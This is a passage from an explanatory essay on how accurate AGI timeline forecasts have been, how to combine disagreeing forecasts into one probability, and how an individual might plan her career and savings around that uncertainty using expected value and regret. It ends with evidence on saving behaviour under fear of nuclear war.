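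Hit rates like these are hard to compare. A forecaster can score well by predicting something obvious, such as that computers will get faster. Most of the old forecasts didn't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. An assessor who knows what happened may also read a vague forecast generously. The differences within a study are more informative than its overall score, because the same judges applied the same standard throughout.

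### The cost of solar power

Energy experts made the opposite error from the early AI researchers: they underestimated progress. Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that climate researchers use. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

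| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 |
| 6% (upper limit of the projections) | 54 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 |

At the average projected rate, solar power would have needed about 62 years to become as cheap as it became in ten.

In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared forecasts from interviews with energy experts against forecasts from simple statistical models, using the actual costs of six technologies in 2019. The experts' 90% ranges were much less likely to contain the true cost. One of the models was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

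cost = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here C₀ is today's cost, Q₀ is the amount produced so far, Q is the amount produced by the later date, and b sets how fast the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, b is about 0.32, and three doublings reduce the cost to 51% of today's level. The formula uses no expert knowledge of silicon or turbines, yet it did better than the experts. However, it requires a forecast of production, and the models also underestimated progress in almost every technology.

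Solar power is a favourable example because people study it for its success. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected his listeners' children to have electricity "too cheap to meter", but US nuclear power stations later became more expensive to build. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected green hydrogen to become cheap much faster than it did. Extending a trend works well only when the trend has already run for some time, as it had for solar panels by 2010.

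### Which of these advantages AI timelines have

Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate in Tetlock's work and in the comparison by Fye and colleagues. Steady, measured trends helped with forecasts about computers and solar power, and feedback helped the tournament forecasters. The benefit of clear criteria is harder to demonstrate because nobody can score vague forecasts for comparison, but feedback is impossible without clear criteria.

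| Condition | Forecasts for the next year or two | Forecasts of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | Yes | Only for people who expect it very soon |
| Clear criteria | Usually, for benchmarks and revenue | Rarely |
| Feedback | Yes | None so far |
| Steady measured trend | Yes, though often brief | For computing power, but not for the ability to do whole jobs |

People argue most about the last row. Measured trends in AI tend to be short, because models reach the top of a test and researchers have to write another. When MMLU appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Solar prices, by contrast, were measured in the same units for decades. METR's time horizon was meant to last longer, but it too has run short of tasks.

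Forecasters can't use even a reliable trend to predict when an event will happen unless they know what level the trend must reach. In 1967 a good forecaster could have projected the speed of computers thirty years ahead and still not have known what speed would beat the world chess champion. Forecasters who predict a date for AGI by extending trends in computing power or time horizons have the same difficulty.

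Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between progress that needs a lot of work and progress that needs a new idea is still useful, because it doesn't depend on the faulty column. Managers can estimate the first kind fairly well, but nobody has a good way to predict when the second will happen. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians rarely tried to predict when someone would prove it, and Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. A proof came 14 years later. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, it could arrive earlier or later than people expect.

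### How far the analogy goes

Until an event first happens, every dated prediction of it is either wrong or still open, so we should expect to find failed predictions of AGI whether it is two years away or two hundred. By 1990, forecasts of a computer chess champion had been failing for thirty years, but anyone who concluded that they would always fail would have been proved wrong in 1997.

The early optimists also had much less evidence. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs, and he had no measurements of how fast they were improving. Forecasters today can test systems that write most of the code at some AI companies. Better evidence doesn't guarantee a better forecast, as Google's working cars showed, but the failure of a guess made in 1957 is hardly a reason to reject a calculation made from 2026 data without finding a fault in it.

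The old record is more useful for judging how wide a forecast should be. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as they expected. Solar power reached its 2020 cost about six times as fast as the average projection implied. Errors of those sizes would turn a forecast of AGI in ten years into a range from under two years to forty. Both cases are famous because the errors were large, so most forecasts should do better. But these forecasters were among the best informed of their time, and their record doesn't support the precision a present-day expert claims by allowing only two or three years on either side of a date ten years away.

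## Combining forecasts that disagree into a probability of one's own

An office worker who turns 65 in 2039 might want to know the chance that AI will be able to do her work by then. LEAP's experts put AGI by that year at roughly 20%. The AI Futures Project gives at least 35% to a stronger system before 2028. ESPAI's respondents gave two answers, decades apart, depending on how the question was worded. People who have studied the subject for years still disagree, so she can't settle the dispute by reading more, but she can combine the forecasts in a way that makes her own assumptions explicit.

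### Means, medians and odds

The simplest method is to take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, but this mean hardly reacts to extreme answers. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, which average to 5.5%. If the lower forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely.

The geometric mean of odds changes much more. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the two forecasters' odds, taking the square root and converting back to a probability gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. This method suits forecasters who have good reasons for their extreme answers, but it fails badly with careless ones, because a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the result. Adamczewski could not use it on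 ESPAI because too many of the survey's fitted curves lie very close to 0% or 100%.

The median takes the middle answer and ignores how extreme the outer ones are. For early years, ESPAI's median probability is lower than its mean because a minority of respondents gave high probabilities, which pulled the mean up. For late years, the median is higher than the mean. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

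### When an average beats one expert

Under the Brier score, the benefit of averaging is exact. If n forecasters give probabilities pᵢ with mean p̄, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

(p̄ − x)² = average of (pᵢ − x)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term, the spread of the answers, is never negative, so the mean can't score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. Suppose three experts say 10%, 30% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores average 0.45, while their mean of 40% scores 0.36. The expert who said 80% did far better, with 0.04, but a listener had no way to pick that expert beforehand.

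Averaging helps most when some forecasters err high and others low. In the 2022 tournament, both groups erred low. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability, and experts 21.4%, to the score that AI later reached on the MATH benchmark, so averaging them to about 15% corrects little of the error. Averaging also works badly when one person plainly knows something the rest don't, such as an engineer who has just inspected a bridge that the others have only driven over.

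### A hundred people who read the same papers

If two doctors independently examine a patient who seemed 50% likely to have an illness, and each arrives at 70%, the combined probability should be about 84%, because each doctor's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. If both looked at the same X-ray, it stays at 70%, because the second doctor only interpreted the same evidence.

A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters to which a group of n is equivalent, when the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ:

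n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters to whom 100 people are equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging a thousand forecasts is only about as informative as averaging 3.3 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is probably high. For example, Kokotajlo, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra all issued unusually urgent warnings in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies METR's assessment of Anthropic as the most influential new evidence behind such alarm. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, and few people outside METR and Anthropic can check the redacted data. Lifland and colleagues also name the METR assessment as the biggest influence on their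 new forecasts, which six people share.

Workplaces produce similar clusters. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know more about the models, but they also use the same tools and talk to one another, and they chose to work there.

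Planners should group sources that draw on the same evidence before averaging forecasts. A planner who has read five alarmed essays about the METR assessment, for example, should average their forecasts and then decide how much weight to give the group as a single source.

### Weights from a track record

A forecaster with a better record should get more weight. One method multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what later happened. On the MATH result, this gives the tournament's experts 2.3 times the weight of the superforecasters. Applying it to all four of the AI results on which both groups did badly raises the ratio to about 65, which is far too high because the results have a common cause. If they could only happen together or not at all, the ratio would be under four. Over the whole tournament, neither group was clearly better.

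Individual forecasters' records are just as hard to use. In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges it remarkably accurate, with a few errors such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. But Alexander had joined Kokotajlo's project by then, and anyone looking back over many forecasts will always find a few that did well partly by luck. Kokotajlo's later model did not predict the speed-up that METR reported in November 2026.

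Forecasters' short-range accuracy has also had little relation to their long-range views, so weights should stay fairly close to equal. If track records suggest weights of 75% and 25%, moving each halfway to 50% gives 62.5% and 37.5%.

### A worked example for 2039

The worker first needs to choose one event to forecast. Hers is that AI can do nearly all the desk work of skilled professionals by the end of 2039, whether or not employers have adopted it.

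LEAP's 20% forecast is for a product on sale that a majority of the panel accepts as AGI. The ability could exist somewhat earlier, so she adds five percentage points, though that addition is an assumption.

ESPAI takes more work because she has only the 50% dates for the 2024 round, 2042 for tasks (HLMI) and 2098 for occupations (full automation of labour), so she borrows the shape of the 2023 curves. Between the two rounds, the wait until the 50% date shrank from 24 years to 18 for tasks and from 93 to 74 for occupations. She also assumes that the rest of each curve shrank in proportion, so the 15 years from 2024 to 2039 correspond to 20 years on the 2023 curve for tasks and just under 19 on the one for occupations. For the 2023 tasks curve, Adamczewski gives 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. For the occupations curve, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 10% in 2037, and Adamczewski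 gives 20% in 2051. Straight lines between these points give 43% for tasks and 13% for occupations by 2039. Both questions include physical work, which her definition leaves out, so she adds seven points to each.

For the trend-based forecast, she starts from Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. She assumes their view implies a 90% chance by 2039 under the same condition. She also assumes a 30% chance of a long slowdown, which would cut that chance to 50%. The result is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

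| Source | Starting figure | Assumed adjustment | Chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 20% | +5 points | 25% |
| ESPAI, tasks | 43% (estimated) | +7 points | 50% |
| ESPAI, occupations | 13% (estimated) | +7 points | 20% |
| Trend-based forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | Extended to 2039, with a possible slowdown | 78% |

She gives ESPAI's two curves equal weight, since they come from one survey, which makes ESPAI's figure 35%. She then gives LEAP a weight of 40%, because it is a broad and fairly recent panel. ESPAI gets 30%, because it is larger but two years old. The trend-based forecast gets 30%, because it is the newest but comes from six colleagues who rely heavily on data from one company. All of these weights are assumptions too. The combined chance is

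0.4 × 25% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.3 × 78% = 44%

| Assumed weights (LEAP / ESPAI / trend) | Combined chance by 2039 |
|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 33% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 42% |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 44% |
| Equal | 46% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 59% |

Someone who agrees with Naam that real work inside AI companies lags far behind the extrapolated trends would choose the top row, while someone who trusts the METR assessment would choose the bottom one. Moving ten points of weight from LEAP to the trend-based forecast raises the combined probability by about five points. The averaging method matters much less, since the geometric mean of odds also gives 44% with her original weights. Removing her adjustments to LEAP and ESPAI gives 40%. She could fairly report "a bit under even odds, and between a third and three fifths on weights I find reasonable".

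That range covers only the weights. If the trend-based figure were 60% instead of 78%, the 44% would become 39%.

The calculation also covers only what AI can do. Interpolating linearly between the dates Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten implies a 61% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2039. He also forecasts a further delay before AI does even half of them, with a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years. Combining the two forecasts gives a little over a one in four chance that AI is doing half of knowledge work by 2039. For a worker worried about her salary, the difference between these two probabilities matters as much as the choice of weights.

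### Whether to get ahead of the trend in forecasts

ESPAI's date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round, and the subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes the phrase "sooner than we thought". Readers may be tempted to assume that the next round will move the date earlier again and to adjust their own forecasts now.

Forecasters should not be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who says 40% today but is certain they will say 55% next year already has reason to say 55% now.

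This rule allows a forecaster to move in one direction more often than the other. A forecaster at 40% can correctly expect an 80% chance of rising to 45% and a 20% chance of dropping to 20%, because 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40. The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to the median year, which tends to move later with each year that passes without the event.

ESPAI's record is too short to prove that its forecasts drift predictably. The forecasts have changed only three times between rounds, and the first change moved the HLMI date by only one year. If each change were equally likely to be earlier or later, all three would go in the same direction one time in four. The date for full automation of labour moved later at first.

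The two large moves since 2022 suggest that many researchers were slow to recognize what language models could do. Mowshowitz thinks that many people who revised their dates in November 2026 were slow too. Surprising evidence should change a good forecaster's mind, so a big revision isn't always a sign of an earlier mistake. But some of the evidence in this case was already public. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment.

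Other forecasts have moved later, as the AI Futures Project's did in December 2025. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, said at the time that many people were moving their dates later. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, his reasons were that AI's performance was patchy and that the real world changes slowly. But in April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Anyone who in January had expected the dates to keep moving later would have been wrong.

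It makes more sense to correct an old forecast once, for news that has come out since. If the worker assumes that ESPAI's 2024 respondents would now give dates three years earlier, ESPAI's figure for 2039 rises by about five percentage points and her combined probability by 1.5. The correction is worth making, but her choice of weights affects the combined probability far more.

### One number or a range

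Averaging can still look arbitrary when the answers are far apart. Adamczewski found that the middle half of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048. Their answers on full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, with few people in between. Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with numbers like these.

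Breaking a question into parts sometimes narrows the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. But in scenarios where AI already outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%. Much of the disagreement was probably about whether AI would reach that level, which people can check within a few years.

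If the gap remains, some philosophers recommend imprecise probabilities, which means holding a range such as 33% to 59% without choosing a point inside it. A range can show how well the evidence supports an estimate, which a single number doesn't. The worker's 44% would change if she read one persuasive report. A person who has tossed a bent coin a thousand times and seen 440 heads can also say "44%", but another hundred tosses would barely change that figure.

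The case for using a single probability is that people have to act. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the event happens by 2039, another pays $100 if it doesn't, and each costs $45. For someone who puts the probability between 33% and 59%, the first ticket is worth at least $33 and the second at least $41. A cautious buyer who values each ticket at its minimum refuses both, even though buying both would guarantee a $10 profit. Anyone with a single probability would buy at least one. Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person would consider the two tickets together, but choices that depend on AI seldom come up together.

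The ends of a range are also at least as arbitrary as its middle. The worker made up the weights that produced the 33% and 59%, and putting all the weight on one source at a time would widen the range to 25–78%. A range wide enough that nobody could object to it would be close to 0–100% and would exclude almost nothing.

She can use 44% in her calculations, then check whether the answer changes anywhere between 33% and 59%. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance is above 20%, she should take it throughout that range, and the dispute over weights doesn't affect her decision. If it is worth taking only above 50%, 44% is too low to justify it, but a modest change in the weights would reverse the answer.

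## Arguments for and against planning around the forecasts

The office worker puts the chance that AI will be able to do her work by the end of 2039 at about 44%, with a range of 33% to 59%. She still has to decide whether to live differently because of it. People with similar forecasts give opposite advice, mostly because they disagree about what her choices could achieve if AI did progress quickly.

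### Expected value, regret and option value

Suppose she is considering three plans. With the ordinary plan, she stays in her career, pays into her pension and ignores AI. She could instead bet on fast progress by quitting to retrain for a job in AI and putting all her savings into AI companies. Or she could hedge by keeping her job while building up cash, learning to use AI tools and avoiding commitments she can't undo. The scores below are invented and represent how well she thinks her life would go. "Fast" means that AI can do her work by 2039.

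| Plan | Score if progress is slow | Score if progress is fast | Expected value at 44% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 100 | 40 | 73.6 | 30 |
| Stake everything on fast progress | 30 | 70 | 47.6 | 70 |
| Hedge | 90 | 60 | 76.8 | 10 |

A plan's expected value is its average score, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If p is the probability of fast progress, it equals

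(1 − p) × (score if slow) + p × (score if fast)

The expected value is 100 − 60p for the ordinary plan, 30 + 40p for staking everything and 90 − 30p for the hedge. The hedge has the highest expected value when the probability p is between about 33% and 86%. The ordinary plan is best below that range, and staking everything is best above it.

Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for what actually happened. The hedge scores 90 against a best score of 100 if progress is slow, and 60 against a best score of 70 if progress is fast, so its regret is 10 either way. The minimax regret rule chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is also the hedge. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it appeals to people who think nobody can supply them.

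With these scores, a forecast changes the worker's best choice only if it moves her probability across 33% or 86%. The ordinary plan is better at the 25% she derived from LEAP, but the hedge is better at both her combined 44% and the 78% from the trend-based forecast, so she doesn't have to choose between those two figures. Mistakes close to a threshold lower her expected value only slightly. If the right probability is 25% and she hedges anyway, her expected value is 82.5 instead of 85.

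Option value is the value of being able to change course later. Suppose she could begin with the ordinary plan and still switch to the hedge in time if progress turned out fast. The ordinary plan would then score 100 and 60, at least as good as the hedge in both cases. At a 44% chance of fast progress, the option to switch adds 0.44 × 20 = 8.8 points. She therefore has a reason to hedge now only if some precautions take too long to leave until later. Commitments can also remove option value. Jeff Kaufman, in *Personal AI Planning*, suspects that installing solar panels was a mistake even if the return is good, because he can no longer use the money for anything else.

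### Carrying on as usual is also a bet

A person who ignores AI forecasts is still relying on a forecast that her occupation and qualifications will keep their value for about as long as they used to. Michelle Ma (2025), in *The practical value of flawed models*, argues that people who don't act on a bad model act on some other, unstated model, such as "staying in your current job is usually the right move". That rule works well in ordinary times, but Ma considers it less useful during an unprecedented technological disruption.

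Ma adds that failing to prepare for an early AGI may be worse than preparing for one that doesn't come. Preparing needlessly may cause embarrassment or damage a career, while being unprepared may mean facing mass unemployment, or worse, with only the government's emergency services to rely on.

Ryan Greenblatt defends a general version of this view in the comments on titotal's critique of *AI 2027*. He thinks people should usually act on their best estimates, after allowing for errors in their models and for how badly an action could turn out. In the table, acting on a best estimate of 51% means choosing the hedge, not treating the outcome as certain.

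Another commenter, Anthony DiGiovanni, replies that any precise estimate is arbitrary when the evidence is so ambiguous. He would compare two plans at every probability in a person's range and accept either if neither is better throughout. For someone whose range is 20% to 60%, the hedge beats the ordinary plan at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so both are acceptable. Staking everything, the most drastic plan, is worse than the hedge at every probability in the range, so his rule excludes it. Greenblatt objects that honest ranges would be too wide to give any guidance, but DiGiovanni disagrees about decisions concerning one's own life. If he is right, his rule still gives some guidance, though it is less decisive than Greenblatt's.

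In their advice to governments, Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument from unequal costs, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions, because someone can always point to a worse catastrophe. The losses from preparing too much are also easy to overlook, since nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. An unfinished degree or a trip not taken is just as easy to leave out of a personal calculation. And a catastrophe counts in favour of a precaution only if the precaution would help. A year's savings would help someone who loses her job, but not someone who dies in an engineered pandemic.

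### Choices that matter only if AI changes less

Kaufman bases his own planning on that last point. He works on detecting new pathogens, and when he wrote his post he thought AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes that possibility seriously at work but has mostly ignored it at home. He saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raises his children essentially for "the world of the recent past".

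He reasons that most futures with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad. If everyone ends up rich or dead, how well he saved will hardly matter. His choices matter most if AI turns out to be perhaps only as transformative as the internet, so he plans for that. In the table, this amounts to giving all three plans the same score, say 50, under fast progress. The ordinary plan is then best at any probability of fast progress short of certainty, so the worker doesn't need a forecast.

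*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* starts from the same premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its first piece of advice is to "take the Italy trip", because money saved today will add little to a much richer life in 2040 if AGI goes well, and the saver may be dead if it goes badly.

Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different choices. If someone is choosing between two pension funds, the chance that AGI will make savings pointless reduces the value of both equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. It does affect the choice between saving money and spending it on a trip this year, because the trip is enjoyable whatever happens later. If there were a 44% chance that savings will become pointless, a saved dollar would be worth 56% as much as it otherwise would be. That is a reason to spend some money sooner, which someone planning only for the less dramatic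 futures would miss.

One person replying to Kaufman's post rejects the premise, speculating that money and power could matter enormously at some crucial point in the transition. Medical advances might extend life much further for people who are still alive and can afford them, or people might compete for vast new resources. A reader of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* similarly argues that if $1,000 in investments could become $1 million by 2040 and buy things that don't exist today, it would be better to save the money.

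Suppose this possibility raises the score for staking everything on fast progress from 70 to 500. The plan then has the smallest maximum regret, and the highest expected value at any probability above about 13%. But the result depends on the 500, which nobody knows how to estimate. The same reader admits that capital may be worth nothing by then. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a doctor from India suggests that if a small group controlled the AGI, only someone close to being a billionaire could get a better deal than everyone else. The person who replied to Kaufman doesn't act on the argument, partly because they expect AI progress to stall first. A plan that depends on a huge imagined payoff deserves suspicion, because a large enough payoff would justify almost any sacrifice at almost any probability.

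Futures between the extremes are a bigger problem for Kaufman's argument. The doctor also believes AGI will either fix everything or kill everyone, but he plans for a slow rollout in which people are out of work for years before either happens. He considers this less likely than not, but his savings and a rich country's citizenship would help him most in that case. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expected an outcome between the extremes, with faster growth but fewer adults in work. In such a future, a person's savings and occupation may matter more than they do now. Someone who plans for the futures where choices matter should therefore prepare for AI instead of ignoring it.

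Kaufman's exceptions fit this reading. He would think hard about AI when advising his children on careers. He is also a bit more willing to put up with sore joints than to undergo treatment that hurts now and helps later, because medicine may improve faster than it used to. These choices turn out well if AI changes the world a great deal and he is still alive to benefit.

### Life decisions and flawed models

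titotal's main objection is to the quality of the evidence. As a physicist, titotal expects a model to have strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before anyone makes decisions based on it, and *AI 2027*'s timeline model had neither. titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's data, yet put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. What titotal opposed most was people "basing life decisions" on such a model. The critique ends by recommending plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warning against actions that could "blow up in your face".

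Ma accepts the technical criticism but not the advice. Ma argues that most people have done almost nothing about AI, so those who acted on *AI 2027* may be closer to a sensible response than the majority. People who are extremely uncertain should also allow for a real chance of AGI within a lifetime. Ma looked for examples of the life decisions titotal had in mind and found reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage. Ma thought it fair to save less or delay having a family for a few years, and wrote that even a talented student who drops out to work on AI safety "will be fine".

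Ma is right that these decisions are much less reckless than spending one's life savings, but the harm also depends on the person. Someone who puts off having children from 29 to 32 will probably still be able to have them, while someone who waits from 38 to 41 may not. Leaving university is riskier for a student whose scholarship will lapse than for one who can return next year.

Commenters on titotal's critique argued about whether people need a model at all. Ben West asked which less shoddy model he should base his life decisions on. Another commenter, JWS, replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing among other examples *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that supporters of austerity in Europe relied on before researchers corrected an error in its spreadsheet. JWS suggested that people could also rely on common-sense rules, which probably contain knowledge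 built up over generations. West answered that intuition is also a kind of model and has no special status. A rule such as "finish your degree" has at least worked for millions of people, but none of them graduated when AI could already do the job they had trained for.

Gregory Lewis suggested using a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving very little weight to the one in *AI 2027*. Lifland, who helped build that model, basically agreed with titotal's practical advice. He mostly doesn't think people should do things that would go badly wrong if AGI takes a long time. But he pointed out that choosing a robust plan is hard without at least a vague idea of how likely each outcome is.

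Minimax regret needs no probabilities, so it seems to answer Lifland, but the worker still has to decide which futures to include. If she adds one in which AI makes every early investor immortal, the rule may tell her to buy AI shares. She can exclude that future only by making a rough forecast that it is too unlikely to matter.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz says he thinks titotal sometimes goes too far in demanding that models match past data. In January 2026 titotal noted that METR's steady exponential had held up for nearly a year, while *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve had not. But time horizons have since grown faster than METR's original trend, so anyone who had planned around that trend would also have been surprised.

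### Mowshowitz's advice to worried readers

People can also choose a normal life without dismissing the forecasts. When Mowshowitz wrote *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* in 2023, he thought AGI would very likely destroy everything of value if people built it reasonably soon. His central advice was still that "Normal Life is Worth Living".

He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that people who aren't ready for one will feel stressed about it now. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or perhaps a month, but not for years. Even the shortest timelines he had seen were long enough for debts and neglected plans to cause people problems. Families and employers also need to know that a person is prepared for the future. And someone who has given up a great deal because of a prediction will find it hard to admit it was wrong.

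Mowshowitz uses debt to show how much confidence a drastic plan requires. Suppose someone borrows money that is due in 2033 because she expects the world to end first. If she plans to repay it if she's wrong, she has to prepare for that now, and the loan gains her little. If she doesn't, she will be in serious trouble if the world is still here in 2033. Even someone near-certain that AGI will arrive by 2050 and kill everyone would need a very good use for the money to justify such a loan, because the debt could easily come due first.

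He thinks people need far less certainty than this to warn others or work on the problem. Each action requires a different level of certainty, so a person who keeps paying into a pension may still sincerely believe that AI is dangerous.

Most of his answers to readers follow from this approach. He tells them to continue most of their saving, to have children, and to stay in their jobs for now but consider AI when they next choose one. He also advises them to give fun somewhat more priority and to do the most important things on their wish lists early. When asked for steps that nobody would regret, he recommends staying flexible and says that any such step is something people should have been doing anyway.

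His advice is less convincing for futures between normal life and catastrophe. In 2023 he favoured learning to code, partly because he thought anyone whose coding skills AI had made worthless would have much bigger problems. Three years later, AI writes most of the code at some AI companies, and most people's lives have changed little. Programmers could lose much of their income long before anything happens that makes income unimportant.

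### Plans that work in every case, and when to revise them

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date for AGI. They distinguish investments that are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise, from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. People can sort their own options the same way. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) covers personal preparations such as skills, networks, savings and resilience. Most of these would also help someone who lost their job in an ordinary recession.

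Other parts of the advice don't carry over to individuals. A government can fund ten strategies and accept that seven will fail, but a person usually has one career at a time, and partly training as a doctor doesn't qualify anyone to practice. Governments can also spread losses across millions of people. A household that loses its home bears the loss alone, so it has more reason to avoid plans with a small chance of ruin.

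There may also be no good hedge. Ma gives the example of careers in AI policy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might start working with the current administration right away, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build expertise first. A compromise could do poorly in both cases. If the worker's hedge scored 75 and 50 instead of 90 and 60, it would never have the highest expected value, because the ordinary plan is best when the probability is below 70% and staking everything is best when it is above.

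Minimax regret still favours this worse hedge, because its largest regret is 25 and the ordinary plan's is 30. But if she removes the option of staking everything, the best score under fast progress drops from 70 to 50. The ordinary plan's largest regret then falls to 10 while the hedge's stays at 25, so the rule favours the ordinary plan. Her choice between two moderate plans shouldn't depend on whether she has also listed a reckless one, so she shouldn't rely on this rule alone.

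A person can follow only a few plans at once, so she needs to know when to change them. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a strategy, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. It is already hard to say whether the first has happened, because AI can handle much longer projects when the results are easy to check. Whether the second has happened depends on which tasks count as research.

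Sarma and colleagues warn against responding automatically to indicators of AI progress. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. A person can act faster than a legislature but can also keep reinterpreting the signs. One participant in a LessWrong discussion advised people with very uncertain timelines to do nothing unusual until strong signs appeared that AGI was five to ten years away, and then to manage their savings for the shorter term. When someone asked what such a sign would look like, the participant had no good answer.

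A useful trigger for changing a personal plan specifies the sign to watch for, the action to take and a date for checking. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security policy should respond to what AI can do, while policy on jobs can respond to visible changes in wages and employment. They add that governments must build protections such as better unemployment insurance in advance, because these take years to set up. Similarly, a worker can move her savings within days, so she can wait for clear evidence from her own occupation, such as falling pay or employers no longer hiring juniors. To finish a three-year course in time, she would have to start at least three years ahead, relying on earlier and less certain signs, such as how well AI does her tasks in tests.

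Under the original table, the worker would need evidence about 7.6 times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one to move from 44% to 86% and stake everything on fast progress. A new benchmark record is much weaker evidence, because records would probably be broken in both worlds. Returning to the ordinary plan would take evidence only about 1.6 times as likely in a slow world as in a fast one.

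She can also work out how much a better forecast would help. Her hedge falls 10 points short of the best plan in either case, so even perfect knowledge of the future would gain her only 10 points. A sign that is right 80% of the time would change her estimate to either 76% or 16%. She would keep the hedge at 76% and return to the ordinary plan at 16%, for an average gain of about 2.7 points.

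## What people have done when they believed such forecasts

The office worker's calculation assumes that she will act on the probability she settles on, but people often don't. Most of the evidence on how people respond to forecasts of such large changes is older than today's AI. It concerns Americans who feared nuclear war, a religious group that expected the world to end on a particular Saturday, and medical students who heard that machines would soon replace radiologists.

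### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 the share had dropped to 29%. A 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year. Someone who expects a world war has the same reason to save less as someone who expects AGI to make savings pointless.

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod tested whether fear of nuclear war affected how much Americans saved. He added measures of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for the country's saving since 1945. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater. But the *Bulletin* moved the clock only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, so the comparison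 rests on a few tense periods and a few calm ones, which also differed in inflation, taxes and many other ways.

Slemrod then compared 19 countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher, the saving rate was on average 4.1 points lower. This estimate is suspiciously large. It implies that the fall in American fear between 1983 and 1989 should have raised the saving rate by about nine percentage points, but the rate was lower in 1989 than in 1983. Countries also differ in their pensions, growth and house prices, and a sample of 19 is too small to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of fear.

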